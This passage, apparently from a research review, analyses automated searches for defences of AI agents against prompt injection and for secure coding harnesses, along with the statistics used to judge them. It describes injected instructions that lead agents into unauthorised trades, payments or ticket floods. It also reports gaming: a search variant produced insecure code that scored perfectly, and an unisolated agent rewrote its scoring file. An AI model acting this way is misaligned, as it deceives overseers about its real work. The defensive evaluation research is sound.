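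In the file-system domain, the audit found four name-keyed rules in the unreviewed winner and two in the reviewed one. The unreviewed winner's rules blocked actions outright. One looked for `authorized_keys`, the file that lists who may log in to a machine remotely, and `ProxyCommand`, a setting that makes the login program run a command. The others relied on lists of start-up files, file-transfer programs and messaging tools. The reviewed winner used names only to decide which calls to examine, and a more general check then decided whether to block them. Review had reduced the weakness, but a tool missing from the reviewed winner's list could presumably still escape examination.

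These names also differ in how easily an attacker can avoid them. Login software on real machines looks for `authorized_keys` by default, so an attacker who renames the file usually loses the access he wanted. Blocking changes to that file is a narrow but reasonable rule. A list of file-transfer programs is much weaker, since an attacker can use a program that isn't on it or write a new one. The number of names in a defence is therefore only a rough guide to how brittle it is.

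The unreviewed file-system search had produced less brittle candidates, but the final tie-break picked the brittle one. Ties are likely when one attack is worth five points, and the score doesn't measure whether a rule would still work if a file were renamed. Li and colleagues conclude that review has to come before testing, because a brittle candidate could otherwise earn a high score and become the model for later ones. In this case, though, reviewing the tied finalists might have been enough.

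In some searches in the main experiment, early candidates often blocked specific routes, such as uploading a file, copying it to a hidden temporary folder or saving an encoded version where others could read it. Later candidates replaced these blocks with one general rule that data from a sensitive file may not leave the places the task mentions. This shorter defence also stopped routes that had not appeared during the search.

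A finance defence for another model, Qwen3.7-plus, worked similarly. The user had asked the agent to buy 45 shares, and a planted instruction made it try to sell them. The defence compared the trade with the user's order and refused the sale. It didn't need to find the planted text, so rewording that text would not have helped the attacker.

### The finance exception

Name-keyed rules can't explain the result in finance, because neither winning design contained one. Both designs scored 65 in the search, but the one from the search without review scored 18.6 points lower on the sealed tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to stronger rules in the reviewed design. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the search without review ended up with weaker rules.

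Another finance search for Kimi-K2.5 suggests that a reviewer may help by catching gaps in a rule's logic. An attacker can drain an account by having the agent sell assets and then pay the money to an outsider. The Designer wrote a rule against this sequence, but the reviewer noticed that the attacker could have the agent make the payment first and sell afterwards. The final version blocks whichever action would complete the pair. Because the original flaw was unrelated to names or to fitting the search tasks, a reviewer who knew all the tasks might have found it just as easily.

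The experiment can't separate the benefit of the reviewer's independence from the benefit of having a second reader, because the comparison search had no reviewer. A third version, with a reviewer who could read the search tasks, would separate them. The reviewed search also used more computation. Across the study, Criticizer calls produced 6.8% of the text that the searching models wrote but accounted for 20.7% of the tokens those models had to process afresh, because every review starts from scratch.

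### Two reviewed searches compared

The main results cast more doubt on the size of the effect. They include another reviewed search in each domain for the same target model, with the same Designer model and the same 100 sealed tasks. The reviewer's configuration was different, and other details may have been too. The published utility and attack success rates give these held-out scores:

| Defence for Kimi-K2.5 | Finance | Telecom | File system | Average |
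|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| Searched without review | 50.5 | 76.2 | 50.5 | 59.1 |
| Searched with review, controlled experiment | 69.0 | 85.2 | 81.4 | 78.5 |
| Searched with review, main results | 73.3 | 77.1 | 51.4 | 67.3 |

In the file-system domain, one reviewed search reached 81.4 and the other 51.4. This 30-point difference is about as large as the estimated advantage of review in the experiment. If the main searches replaced the experiment's reviewed ones, the advantage of review would shrink to less than one point in both telecom and the file system, but would still be about 23 points in finance, the one domain where the audit found no name-keyed rules. The average advantage would fall from 19.5 points to 8.

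Searches with other Designers offer some support for review. Li and colleagues tried four more models as Designer, all with a reviewer and all for Kimi-K2.5. The average held-out score over the three domains ranged from 65.7 with GPT-5.6 Terra to 81.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Including the two reviewed sets in the table, all six sets of reviewed searches beat the unreviewed set's 59.1. But even if review had no effect, the unreviewed set could have come last of the seven by chance, and four of the reviewed sets also used a different Designer.

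Changing only the Designer therefore moved the average by almost 16 points. When the team removed the curated list of risks, rules and examples from the domain specification, the held-out score fell by 9.5 points in finance, 11.9 in telecom and 9.5 in the file system. With only one search per arm, the effect of review is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between searches. A separate question is whether 100 sealed tasks can measure such differences reliably.

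### Choosing a winner on 30 tasks

Review also doesn't enlarge the small selection sample. In the main telecom search for Kimi-K2.5, the third candidate scored 95 on the 30 tasks and the sixth scored 90. When Li and colleagues tested both on more of the training data, the third still let 5% of attacks through, while the sixth let none through. They attributed the third candidate's apparent lead in utility to chance.

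The sixth candidate was better because of how it handled an attack that floods the company with support tickets. Each ticket is legitimate by itself because it concerns the caller's own account, so a defence has to count them. An early candidate counted each ticket after the agent had created it, but the agent sent a whole batch of requests at once, so every check ran before the count went up. A later candidate counted the requests before letting them through. In a recorded attack with 20 tickets, it allowed the first eight and refused the rest.

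A sample of 30 tasks may contain one such attack or none, so the score can easily fail to reflect this kind of improvement. In 7 of the 15 main searches, the defence that the team finally reported was not the top scorer on the small sample, so the team must also have used wider training evidence to choose it. That is sensible, but it departs from the rule of taking the highest score. Of the 68 revisions with comparable scores within the searches, 42 raised the score, 17 lowered it and 9 left it unchanged.

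### Comparison with a general optimiser

Li and colleagues also tested whether a search built for ordinary tasks could do the same job. They adapted *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. In its original experiments, a typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The coding agent often worked out why a harness had failed and switched to safer changes after repeated setbacks.

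This comparison used Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark that covers planted instructions, harmful requests and other unsafe behaviour. The target model was GLM-5.2. Both searches could use 48 tasks, and the sealed set had 240, each run once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack. The score here is utility under attack minus ASR. The defence from *Meta-Harness* scored 47.3 on the sealed tasks, and the one from EvoSafeHarness scored 61.9.

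The undefended agent's published rates are 66.3% utility under attack and 14.3% ASR, which gives a score of 52.0. By this measure, the agent did slightly worse with the general optimiser's defence than with no defence. Li and colleagues argue that a search guided only by the score can gain points through broad refusals and through rules tied to surface features of the attacks it has seen. That may have happened here, but the held-out score could also be low because the search never found a good defence. Only a search score much higher than the held-out score would point to overfitting.

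The two systems differ in many other ways. Besides the reviewer, EvoSafeHarness has the domain specification, the principles from earlier defences and the separate analysis of each kind of attack. *Meta-Harness* normally returns a set of candidates with different trade-offs, so someone has to choose among them, and a different choice might have scored better. The comparison is evidence for EvoSafeHarness as a whole, on one benchmark with one target model, but it can't isolate the effect of review.

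### Replication and criticism

No other group appears to have repeated the review experiment or published a detailed criticism of it. Wang and colleagues leave EvoSafeHarness out of their comparison of defences, but they warn that repeatedly optimising against one family of attacks may produce defences that suit only the benchmark. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a perfect score on 30 search tasks as reward hacking, which is consistent with that concern but doesn't test the effect of review.

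The evidence for independent review comes from the system's developers, who ran one search per arm for a single target model. The same judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assessed the attacks in every domain, so any blind spot would affect both arms. Repeating the search several times in each arm would be the best way to test whether independent review helps, and testing the candidates is fairly cheap. Running the target models and the judge for all 22 archives cost $183 in total, before savings from staged testing and not counting the Designer's own work.

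## Tests on unfamiliar tasks, benchmarks and tools

In the review experiment, the sealed tasks came from the same simulated businesses as the search tasks, with the same tools and probably similar wording. *Harmony Harness*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, also tests searched agents on kinds of security flaw that the search never saw. Its agents write software, which counts as secure if it withstands a known exploit. Nobody plants instructions for the agents to read, so the study shows only how far searched security carries over to new coding problems. A transfer test by Li and colleagues comes closer to showing whether a searched defence still resists injected instructions when the tasks change.

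### Three sets of coding tasks

SecRepoBench, one of the study's two main benchmarks, uses real C and C++ projects. The agent receives a project with a passage of code missing and must fill it in without leaving a known vulnerability. The grader builds the project, runs its tests and then runs an exploit written for that vulnerability. In BaxBench, the other benchmark, the agent writes the whole server side of a web application, which is then checked with functional tests and working attacks. The agent doesn't see the exploits in either benchmark.

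Each task tests whether the code works and whether it resists the exploit. The joint rate is the share of tasks on which it does both.

The team divided 90 SecRepoBench tasks into three sets of 30, and 84 BaxBench tasks into three sets of 28. The optimiser works only on the first set. The second contains more tasks of the same kinds. SecRepoBench's third set contains only tasks from crash families that don't occur in the first. A crash family is a way for faulty code to fail, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. The paper doesn't explain what makes BaxBench's third set unfamiliar.

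Harmony Harness keeps several harnesses at once, each for a different balance between function and security. A new version replaces an old one if its largest weighted shortfall from the best rates seen so far is smaller. For example, if the best rates are 80% for both measures and the two are weighted equally, a harness with 80% function and 60% security has a higher average than one with 68% on both. But the first harness's largest shortfall is 20 points and the second's is 12, so the search would choose the second.

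At the end, the team scores each harness version tried by the lower of its two search rates and picks the version with the highest score. Ties go to the earlier generation. The team does not use either held-out set to make this choice. Gemini 3.6 Flash both wrote the harnesses and solved the tasks.

### How much security survived

The comparison includes three versions of *Meta-Harness*, one aimed at improving function, one at improving security and one at improving both. It also includes the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier system that rewrites a coding agent's program. In this comparison, DGM received a single reward combining function and security. The team ran both systems from their developers' released code.

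The table gives each method's gain in security over the starting harness on SecRepoBench, in percentage points. The last column is the gain on unfamiliar crash families divided by the gain on the search set.

| Search method | Search set | Held-out, familiar families | Held-out, unfamiliar families | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 | −103% |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 | 25% |
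| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 | 20% |
| DGM, combined reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 | 55% |

*Harmony Harness* presents the last column as the share of security that survives a distribution shift. The middle column, calculated from the paper's raw scores, suggests that the shift doesn't explain the older methods' losses. On new tasks from familiar families, DGM had already lost its whole gain, and the two *Meta-Harness* versions that optimised security had lost most or all of theirs. None of the three lost any more on unfamiliar families. Their searches seem to have fitted the particular 30 tasks, which an ordinary sealed set would have revealed.

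Harmony Harness resisted 93.3% of exploits on both the search set and the familiar held-out set, so the generalisation gap between them was zero. Its rate fell to 66.7% on unfamiliar families. Part of that fall comes from harder tasks, since the starting harness also dropped, from 56.7% on the search set to 46.7% on the unfamiliar families. SWE-agent, an off-the-shelf coding agent running an Opus model, had a joint rate of 44.4% overall and 26.7% on the unfamiliar families.

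On BaxBench the losses were more gradual:

| Search method | Search set | Held-out, familiar | Held-out, unfamiliar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.6 | +3.6 | −7.1 | −197% |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +17.9 | +10.7 | +3.6 | 20% |
| Meta-Harness, both | +14.3 | +7.1 | +3.6 | 25% |
| DGM, combined reward | +10.7 | 0.0 | +3.6 | 34% |
| Harmony Harness | +21.4 | +14.3 | +10.7 | 50% |

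Here the two security-seeking versions of *Meta-Harness* kept half or more of their gain on familiar tasks and lost much of the rest on unfamiliar ones, which is closer to the pattern the paper describes. But these percentages could easily change, because a gain of 3.6 points is only one task out of 28.

The SecRepoBench results look better when measured by the joint rate. Harmony Harness raised it by 30.0 points on both the search set (from 46.7% to 76.7%) and unfamiliar families (from 36.7% to 66.7%). On BaxBench, its gain was 25.0 points on the search set but only 10.7 on the unfamiliar set. DGM raised the joint rate on both search sets, but scored one task below its starting harness on both unfamiliar sets.

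Each published rate is the mean of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. Each of its 54 main SecRepoBench rates corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 30. The mean of three differing runs would often fall between whole numbers, so either the runs agreed remarkably well or the rates were averaged in a way the paper doesn't describe. Harmony Harness ranks above the others on both benchmarks, but differences of one or two tasks among the rest mean little.

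### Moving to another benchmark

The team then ran harnesses searched on one benchmark, unchanged, on the other. In the test from SecRepoBench to BaxBench, the starting joint rate was 42.9%. The *Meta-Harness* version scored 39.3% and the Harmony Harness version 57.1%. From BaxBench to SecRepoBench, the starting rate was 46.7%. The *Meta-Harness* version scored 36.7% and the Harmony Harness version 70.0%, which is 6.7 points below the result of a search on SecRepoBench itself.

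The *Meta-Harness* version tested on SecRepoBench scored 13.4 points lower on security and 16.7 points lower on function than the starting harness. The search, which used web applications, had apparently made the agent worse at repairing C code.

Harmony Harness stores its code in two parts, one for general methods and one for facts about the current benchmark, and only the general part moves to a new benchmark. When the optimiser makes a change, it first decides whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working. For instance, an agent can look up which build tool a project uses, so the step that does this belongs in the general part. A separate operation called `generalize` later checks for misplaced pieces, such as a fixed file path in the general part, and either moves them or replaces them with steps that look up the information.

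This division is a plausible reason for the better transfer, but the paper's evidence for it is mixed. The test of `generalize` used six search tasks, and in each of two settings, one more task was solved with the operation than without it. But according to the paper, a correct re-sorting shouldn't change the search score and should help only outside the search, so the test should have measured performance there.

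A comparison on the 60 held-out SecRepoBench tasks is more informative. The starting harness had a joint rate of 43.3%, and a search that rewrote it as one block had a lower rate of 35.0%. Letting the optimiser edit tools, skills and control logic separately raised the search's rate by 23.3 points, to 58.3%. The full system, in which a planner also designs a new workflow for each task, added another 18.4 points and reached 76.7%. However, the planner may simply make the agent stronger on any task. The full system also used about 63,000 tokens per task on BaxBench, twice as many as the starting harness. The 35.0% is hard to interpret too, because another of the paper's tables gives the same results for a search that lacked feedback from running the code.

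That table also follows one search, run without the planner, over three generations. On familiar families, the joint rate of each generation's best harness rose from 56.7% to 60.0% and then 66.7%. On unfamiliar families, it rose from 43.3% to 56.7%, then fell to 46.7%. The fall is only three tasks, but it is consistent with the search having begun to specialise.

On a third benchmark, CWEval, the agent instead writes a single function from a description, in one of five languages. The harness found by searching on BaxBench reached a joint rate of 87.4% over 357 tasks, compared with 73.1% for the same model answering in one attempt through Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The gain was about 14 points in both C and C++, which BaxBench doesn't include. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from the advantage of working in several steps. The starting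 harness would have been a better baseline, but the paper doesn't report that harness's result on CWEval.

### A perfect score from insecure code

An appendix to *Harmony Harness* describes a variant of the search whose winning harness scored 100% for both function and security on the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks. The starting harness met both criteria on 46.7% of the same tasks. The team read the winning harness's working logs and found that the code was not secure.

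The variant differed from an ordinary run in two ways. The optimiser could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new version whose functional pass rate didn't fall. As described, this acceptance rule doesn't depend on security, so the perfect security score probably came more from the error output than from selection. The paper blames accepting versions based on results from the same tasks the optimiser was working on.

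An exploit test runs one particular attack, so code can pass it without being safe. For example, a function might reject the exact input the exploit sends but still let a slightly longer one overrun the same block of memory. The paper doesn't say whether the variant did this. It says that none of the variant's security would transfer, but it gives no held-out score for the variant, so this claim is an inference. The logs do support the claim that the search score was false.

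The paper reports that one of DGM's harnesses assumed every task involved a program reading past the end of a buffer in the code that decodes UTF-8, a common text format. Another had a fixed list of remedies for writing past the end of a buffer, and a third assumed that the program had reserved one unit too little memory for text in an older format. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to accept it. These assumptions are narrower than crash families, which may be why DGM gained nothing even on familiar families.

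A harness can also reach a perfect score by changing the test. When the team deliberately ran a search without its usual isolation, the agent immediately changed the file that computed the score, and the reported scores were then 100% on every measure. In normal runs, each evaluation runs in a container with no access to the network or the held-out tasks, and the system restores the scoring files after every edit. These protections prevent this kind of tampering, but they did not prevent the subtler cheating by the variant with the raw error output, which reached its perfect score while they were in place.

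The ordinary system also has an overfitting check, in which a language model reads each change and estimates the risk that it fits only the search tasks. Like the reviewer in EvoSafeHarness, this judge isn't given the task logs. The paper describes a test of the check with 11 kinds of planted overfitting, from task names in the code to habits that suit only the search set's mix of crashes. Four harmless but suspicious-looking changes serve as controls. The paper reports no detection rates, so it is still unknown how well the check works.

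### From AgentDojo to AgentDyn

Li and colleagues tested whether a defence against injected instructions transfers by taking the one they had found on *AgentDojo* and running it unchanged on AgentDyn. The two benchmarks differ in subject matter and in how far ahead an agent can plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentDyn* that an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks completely before it reads anything. For example, if the user asks it to pay a bill in a named file, it will read the file and send the money. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

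All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and they also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction found in outside content can therefore do well on AgentDojo and fail on AgentDyn. AgentDyn tasks also average 7.1 steps, 33 tools and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5, 20 and 1.4 in AgentDojo.

These are the averages over three target models, in per cent:

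| Defence | Utility on AgentDojo | Utility on AgentDyn | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 73.3 | 27.4 | 12.8 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 74.6 | 38.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Progent | 75.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When moved to unfamiliar tasks, the searched defence lost 7.8 points of utility but still stopped every attack. Its utility advantage over the undefended agent fell from 11.3 points to 1.7, but a defence that doesn't reduce utility on unfamiliar tasks is still a good result. In one task, the user asked to reorder a shirt, and the defended agent completed the purchase, while the undefended agent put the shirt in the cart and stopped to ask for confirmation.

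The defence had less to stop on AgentDyn. With GLM-5.2, one of the three models, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. The test may also have used fewer than AgentDyn's 560 attack cases, because several attack success rates published for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro fit a run of 60 cases and not one of 560. If the searched defence also faced only 60, zero successes would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 5%.

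The wording of the attacks may not have been new either, because the AgentDojo search used a standard template called `important_instructions`, which AgentDyn also uses by default. Both benchmarks also include email and banking. The transfer is good evidence that the defence didn't depend on AgentDojo's tools or on fixed plans, but it provides little evidence of how the defence handles instructions phrased differently.

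Li and colleagues ran a small probe of changed names and wording on the finance defences from the review experiment. They took harmful actions that a defence had blocked, renamed the target, moved the destination or rephrased the instruction, and submitted them again. The winning defences with and without review each let through three of seven such cases (42.9%), although the audit had found no rules keyed to names in either. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a defence can pass an audit for literal names and still fail when an attacker makes simple changes.

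### Hand-designed defences fail too

The three hand-designed defences in the table lost far more utility than the searched one, but Li and colleagues rebuilt all three, so the size of the losses is uncertain. Li, Wen and colleagues describe CaMeL as keeping high utility on AgentDojo, while the rebuilt version reached only 41.0% there. Some of its weakness may come from the rebuilding or the choice of models, so the claim that EvoSafeHarness doubles CaMeL's utility deserves some caution.

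AgentDyn's own tests of ten published defences confirm the direction of the losses, and the paper gives reasons for them. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before it reads outside data, so the program has no step for legitimate instructions that CaMeL later finds on a web page. DRIFT also depends on its first plan, though it can revise that plan to some extent, and Progent's permissions become harder to set correctly as the number of tools grows. Two filters that remove suspicious text, ProtectAI and PIGuard, brought utility close to zero because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Other defences kept the agent useful but stopped too few attacks.

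Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested is ready for real use. They also argue that existing benchmarks have influenced how people design defences, which suggests that people can overfit to benchmarks too. An engineer who tests on AgentDojo for months will learn that sticking strictly to the first plan does little harm to scores there, much as an automatic optimiser would. Poor results on new tasks are therefore not unique to automated search.

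The comparison favours the searched defence in one respect, because the EvoSafeHarness team knew what AgentDyn would require when it designed its search, and the designers of CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent did not. Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to expose the assumptions behind existing defences, and it appeared in February 2026, seven months before EvoSafeHarness. Chaowei Xiao is an author of both papers. The search itself never used AgentDyn's tasks.

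### Leaving out one source at a time

Both transfer studies depend on very few benchmark pairs, and other pairs might have given a different result. *When Benchmarks Lie* addresses this problem for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It collects 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), indirect injections and attempts to extract hidden information. It then trains a simple classifier to recognise attacks from a language model's internal activity.

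Researchers usually mix the data, train on one part and test on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the classifier on 17 datasets and tests it on the eighteenth, then repeats this for each dataset. The usual method overstated performance by 8.4 points of AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. For single datasets, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1% to 25%, so testing on only one unfamiliar dataset could have made the problem look trivial or severe.

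The study traces part of the loss to shortcuts. Of the features that mattered most to the classifier, 28% depended on which datasets were included, not on what the prompts meant. For example, if every prompt in one collection is an attack and ends with a blank line, a classifier can learn to treat blank lines as dangerous. That rule will also score well on an ordinary held-out split from the same collection. PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard and language models acting as judges had trouble with unfamiliar attacks too, detecting only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks aimed at agents.

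These classifiers learned from labelled examples, so the 8.4 points can't be used as an estimate for a search that writes code, but the same procedure could easily be applied to one. The telephone company could collect attacks from six authors, search on five authors' tasks, test the winner on the sixth author's tasks, and repeat this for each author. A rule that recognises one author's style would gain nothing when that author's tasks are the test. Retraining a simple classifier 18 times takes little computing, but here each round requires a complete new search. The six rounds would also produce six different defences, so the average result would measure the search method rather than the defence the company finally installs.

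## How to measure and read a gap

The largest gap in the review experiment was +46.4 points, for the reviewed file-system defence. Overfitting would make the gap negative, so this one probably means only that the search tasks were harder. Similarly, a hard sealed set could produce a gap of −15 points for a defence that hasn't overfitted at all, and so could chance with sets this small. Few papers publish the corrections and error margins needed to tell these cases apart, but readers can work out many of them from the published rates. Figures described below as calculated were worked out this way and do not appear in the papers.

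### Correcting for difficulty

The simplest correction is to run the undefended agent on both sets and compare how much the defence improves the score on each. The telephone company's winner scored 80 in the search and 65 on the sealed tasks, and the undefended agent scored 40 in the search. If the undefended agent scores 30 on the sealed tasks, the defence has added 40 points in the search and 35 on the sealed tasks. The correction then changes the gap from −15 to −5.

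Li and colleagues published the undefended agent's score on the sealed file-system tasks, 7.1, but not its score on the search tasks. They must have at least part of the search score, because their search compares each candidate with the undefended agent after 12 tasks. The reviewed defence gained equally on both sets only if the undefended agent scored about −39 (calculated) on the search tasks, for instance by completing half the harmless tasks and letting nine in ten attacks through. On the sealed tasks it completed 80% and let through 73%, so a score of −39 is possible only if the search set was much harder.

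*Harmony Harness* reports the starting harness's results on every set, so the correction can be made there. These are the numbers of SecRepoBench tasks on which the code withstood the exploit, calculated from the published percentages:

| Set of 30 tasks | Starting harness | Searched harness | Gain | Share of starting failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 17 | 28 | 11 | 85% |
| Held-out, familiar | 20 | 28 | 8 | 80% |
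| Held-out, unfamiliar | 14 | 20 | 6 | 38% |

The plain gap on familiar tasks is zero, but comparing gains makes it −10 points because those tasks were easier to begin with. The starting harness failed only 10 of them, so no search could have gained 11. As a share of the failures available to fix, the two results are nearly equal. Subtracting one gain from the other assumes that a defence can gain as much on an easy set as on a hard one, which isn't true near the top of the scale. On unfamiliar tasks, the harness did clearly worse by either method.

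The same idea can test a single edit. To check whether a suspicious edit overfits, *Harmony Harness* compares a harness with a copy that contains only that edit. The edit counts as overfitting if it raises the search score but does not raise the held-out score.

A second correction is to compare the gaps of two defences that faced the same two sets. In the review experiment, the reviewed winner's gap was higher than the unreviewed winner's by 18.6 points in finance, 19.0 in telecom and 41.0 in the file system (calculated). Any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out, so the puzzling +46.4 no longer matters by itself.

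These differences also need careful reading because they reflect both held-out and search scores. Of the 41.0 points, 31.0 come from the reviewed defence's higher held-out score and 10 from its lower search score. A defence can therefore improve its gap relative to another's by scoring lower in the search. A company choosing between the two defences needs only the 31.0-point difference in held-out scores, since both ran on the same sealed tasks. The difference between gaps shows whether one search's score was more misleading than the other's.

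### How far chance can move a gap

A defence with a true utility of 80% and a true ASR of 15% had a standard error of 15 points on 10 harmless requests and 20 attacks, the likely mix in Li and colleagues' search sample. On their sealed mix of 30 harmless requests and 70 attacks, the standard error falls to 8.5 points. For the gap between the two scores, this gives (calculated):

standard error of the gap = √(15.0² + 8.5²) = 17.2 points

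95% margin = 1.96 × 17.2 ≈ 34 points

The unreviewed winners' gaps of −14.5 in finance and −18.8 in telecom are well within this margin. Only the +46.4 gap is outside it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the search set, so even unlimited sealed tasks would reduce the margin to just 29 points.

The margin also depends on what the company wants to know. If it only wants to know how far a search score of 80 overstated this defence's performance, the 80 is fixed and only the held-out score is uncertain, so the margin is about 17 points. If it wants to know whether the search fitted false rules, the margin is 34 points, because it must also allow for chance in which 30 tasks it drew.

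Even these margins may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars from the normal curve are usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred examples. The problem is most obvious when the measured rate is zero. One of Li and colleagues' defences let through none of 70 attacks, and the normal formula would give that result a margin of error of zero. Li's team instead used Wilson intervals, which remain sensible near 0% and 100%, and got a range of 0% to 5.2%.

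Related tasks also increase the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Attack sets have a similar structure. In Li and colleagues' finance domain, several types of indirect attack have three sealed tasks each, and a rule that stops one may well stop all three. If outcomes within such a group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the ASR grows by about 40% (calculated). Li and colleagues computed their intervals as if every task were independent.

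A wide margin of error also limits what we can conclude from a disappointing result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, the searched harness changed the score on 34 sealed tasks by +1.2 points with one model, 0 with another and −1.4 with a third. If two harnesses differ on a fifth of 34 tasks in a single run, the margin of error on their difference is about 15 points (calculated), although repeated runs would narrow it. The three results make a large gain unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

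### Comparing defences task by task

Two defences tested on the same tasks allow a more precise comparison than their total scores suggest. If a task is easy for one, it's usually easy for the other, and this shared part of the luck cancels. Miller recommends working with the difference on each task. By his formula, if two defences' results have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (His worked example puts the saving at a third, apparently by a slip.)

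The usual paired method for attacks that either succeed or fail is McNemar's test. It ignores tasks with the same outcome under both conditions and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split the rest at least as unevenly. In finance, 15 of 70 attacks succeeded against the undefended GLM-5 agent and 7 against the defended one. The defence stopped 10 attacks that had succeeded without it and let through 2 that had failed. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 with probability 0.039. An unpaired comparison of the same two rates gives about 0.06 (calculated), so only the paired test puts this result below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

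Li and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare defended with undefended agents, and ASR fell significantly in 13 of 15 cases. They published no such test for the searches with and without review. The published totals still limit what one could show, because they fix the smallest and largest number of tasks on which two winners can have disagreed. All but the first column of figures below are calculated:

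| Domain | Reviewed minus unreviewed held-out score | Standard error, unpaired | Difference in standard errors, unpaired | Difference in standard errors, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 18.6 | 12.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Telecom | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| File system | 31.0 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 to 3.9 |

A difference of about 2 standard errors or more is hard to attribute to chance. Without pairing, only the file-system difference is that large, and it remains so however the two winners' successes overlapped. The finance result might become convincing if the winners mostly failed on the same tasks. The telecom result would be borderline even with the greatest possible overlap. The average difference over the three domains is 19.5 points, with an unpaired standard error of 6.5, so the random choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

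Pairing can't be used on the gap of a single defence, because its search and held-out scores come from different tasks. Running each task several times reduces the variance of any score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

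### How much one search differs from the next

None of these tests measures how much the results would vary if someone ran the search again, and Li and colleagues note that their intervals leave this variation out. Their results suggest that it is large, since the two reviewed file-system searches ended 30 points apart, though the different review configurations may explain part of that difference.

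The paper contains other reviewed searches for Kimi-K2.5 that give a better idea of the spread. Besides those two, there is one that started without the principles from earlier defences and four with different Designer models. That makes seven per domain, all tested on the same sealed tasks. The means and standard deviations are calculated:

| Held-out scores for Kimi-K2.5 | Finance | Telecom | File system |
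|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewed searches, range | 59.5 to 85.2 | 70.5 to 85.2 | 51.4 to 81.4 |
| Mean | 70.4 | 77.6 | 68.5 |
| Standard deviation | 9.1 | 5.4 | 11.1 |
| One unreviewed search | 50.5 | 76.2 | 50.5 |

The unreviewed search ranked last of the eight in finance and the file system, and fifth in telecom. Compared with the mean of the seven reviewed searches, it scored about 20 points lower in finance, 18 in the file system and 1 in telecom. The average gap of 13 points is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit of review than the experiment's 19.5, but it is still imperfect because the seven searches differ in ways other than chance and each domain has only one unreviewed search.

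The experiment's three reviewed searches are also the comparison group in the test of starting principles. If the file-system search reached 81.4 by luck, its score makes both review and the starting principles look more valuable than they are. The file-system search without those principles scored 71.9, 20 points more than the main search that had them.

Researchers working on ordinary tasks have seen the same problem. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) ran an evolutionary search on 120 tasks. Repeating the search from one frozen set of starting seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.19 solved tasks, but drawing new seeds each time gave 2.24. The error bar from the frozen seeds was therefore more than ten times too small. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task,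 the strategy that looked worst with a single starting seed was the best with forty.

Search results don't always vary this much. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which searches for configurations of a personal assistant, reports an average standard deviation of 1.4 points between searches, compared with gains of 13 to 32 points. *M⋆* (2026) searches for better ways to manage an agent's memory. In five independent searches on each of three benchmarks, 14 of the 15 results beat the strongest fixed method. Defence searches may vary more because a single rule can stop or let through a family of attacks, but nobody has shown this directly.

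If repeated searches have a standard deviation of 11 points, five searches per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 22 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points with the same probability would take about 20 searches per arm. Both estimates are calculated.

### Why retention ratios mislead

*Harmony Harness* summarises its losses as the share of the gain kept on unfamiliar tasks. This retention ratio is unstable when the gains are small. On SecRepoBench, 3.3 points is one task in 30. The ratio of −103% for the function-only version of *Meta-Harness* comes from one task gained on the search set and one lost on the unfamiliar set. If the harness had lost a task on both sets, its ratio would have been +100%.

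The next table converts the gains to whole tasks and shows the calculated effect of changing each of the two counts by one.

| Method and benchmark | Tasks gained, search set | Tasks gained, unfamiliar set | Published ratio | Ratio if each count changes by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
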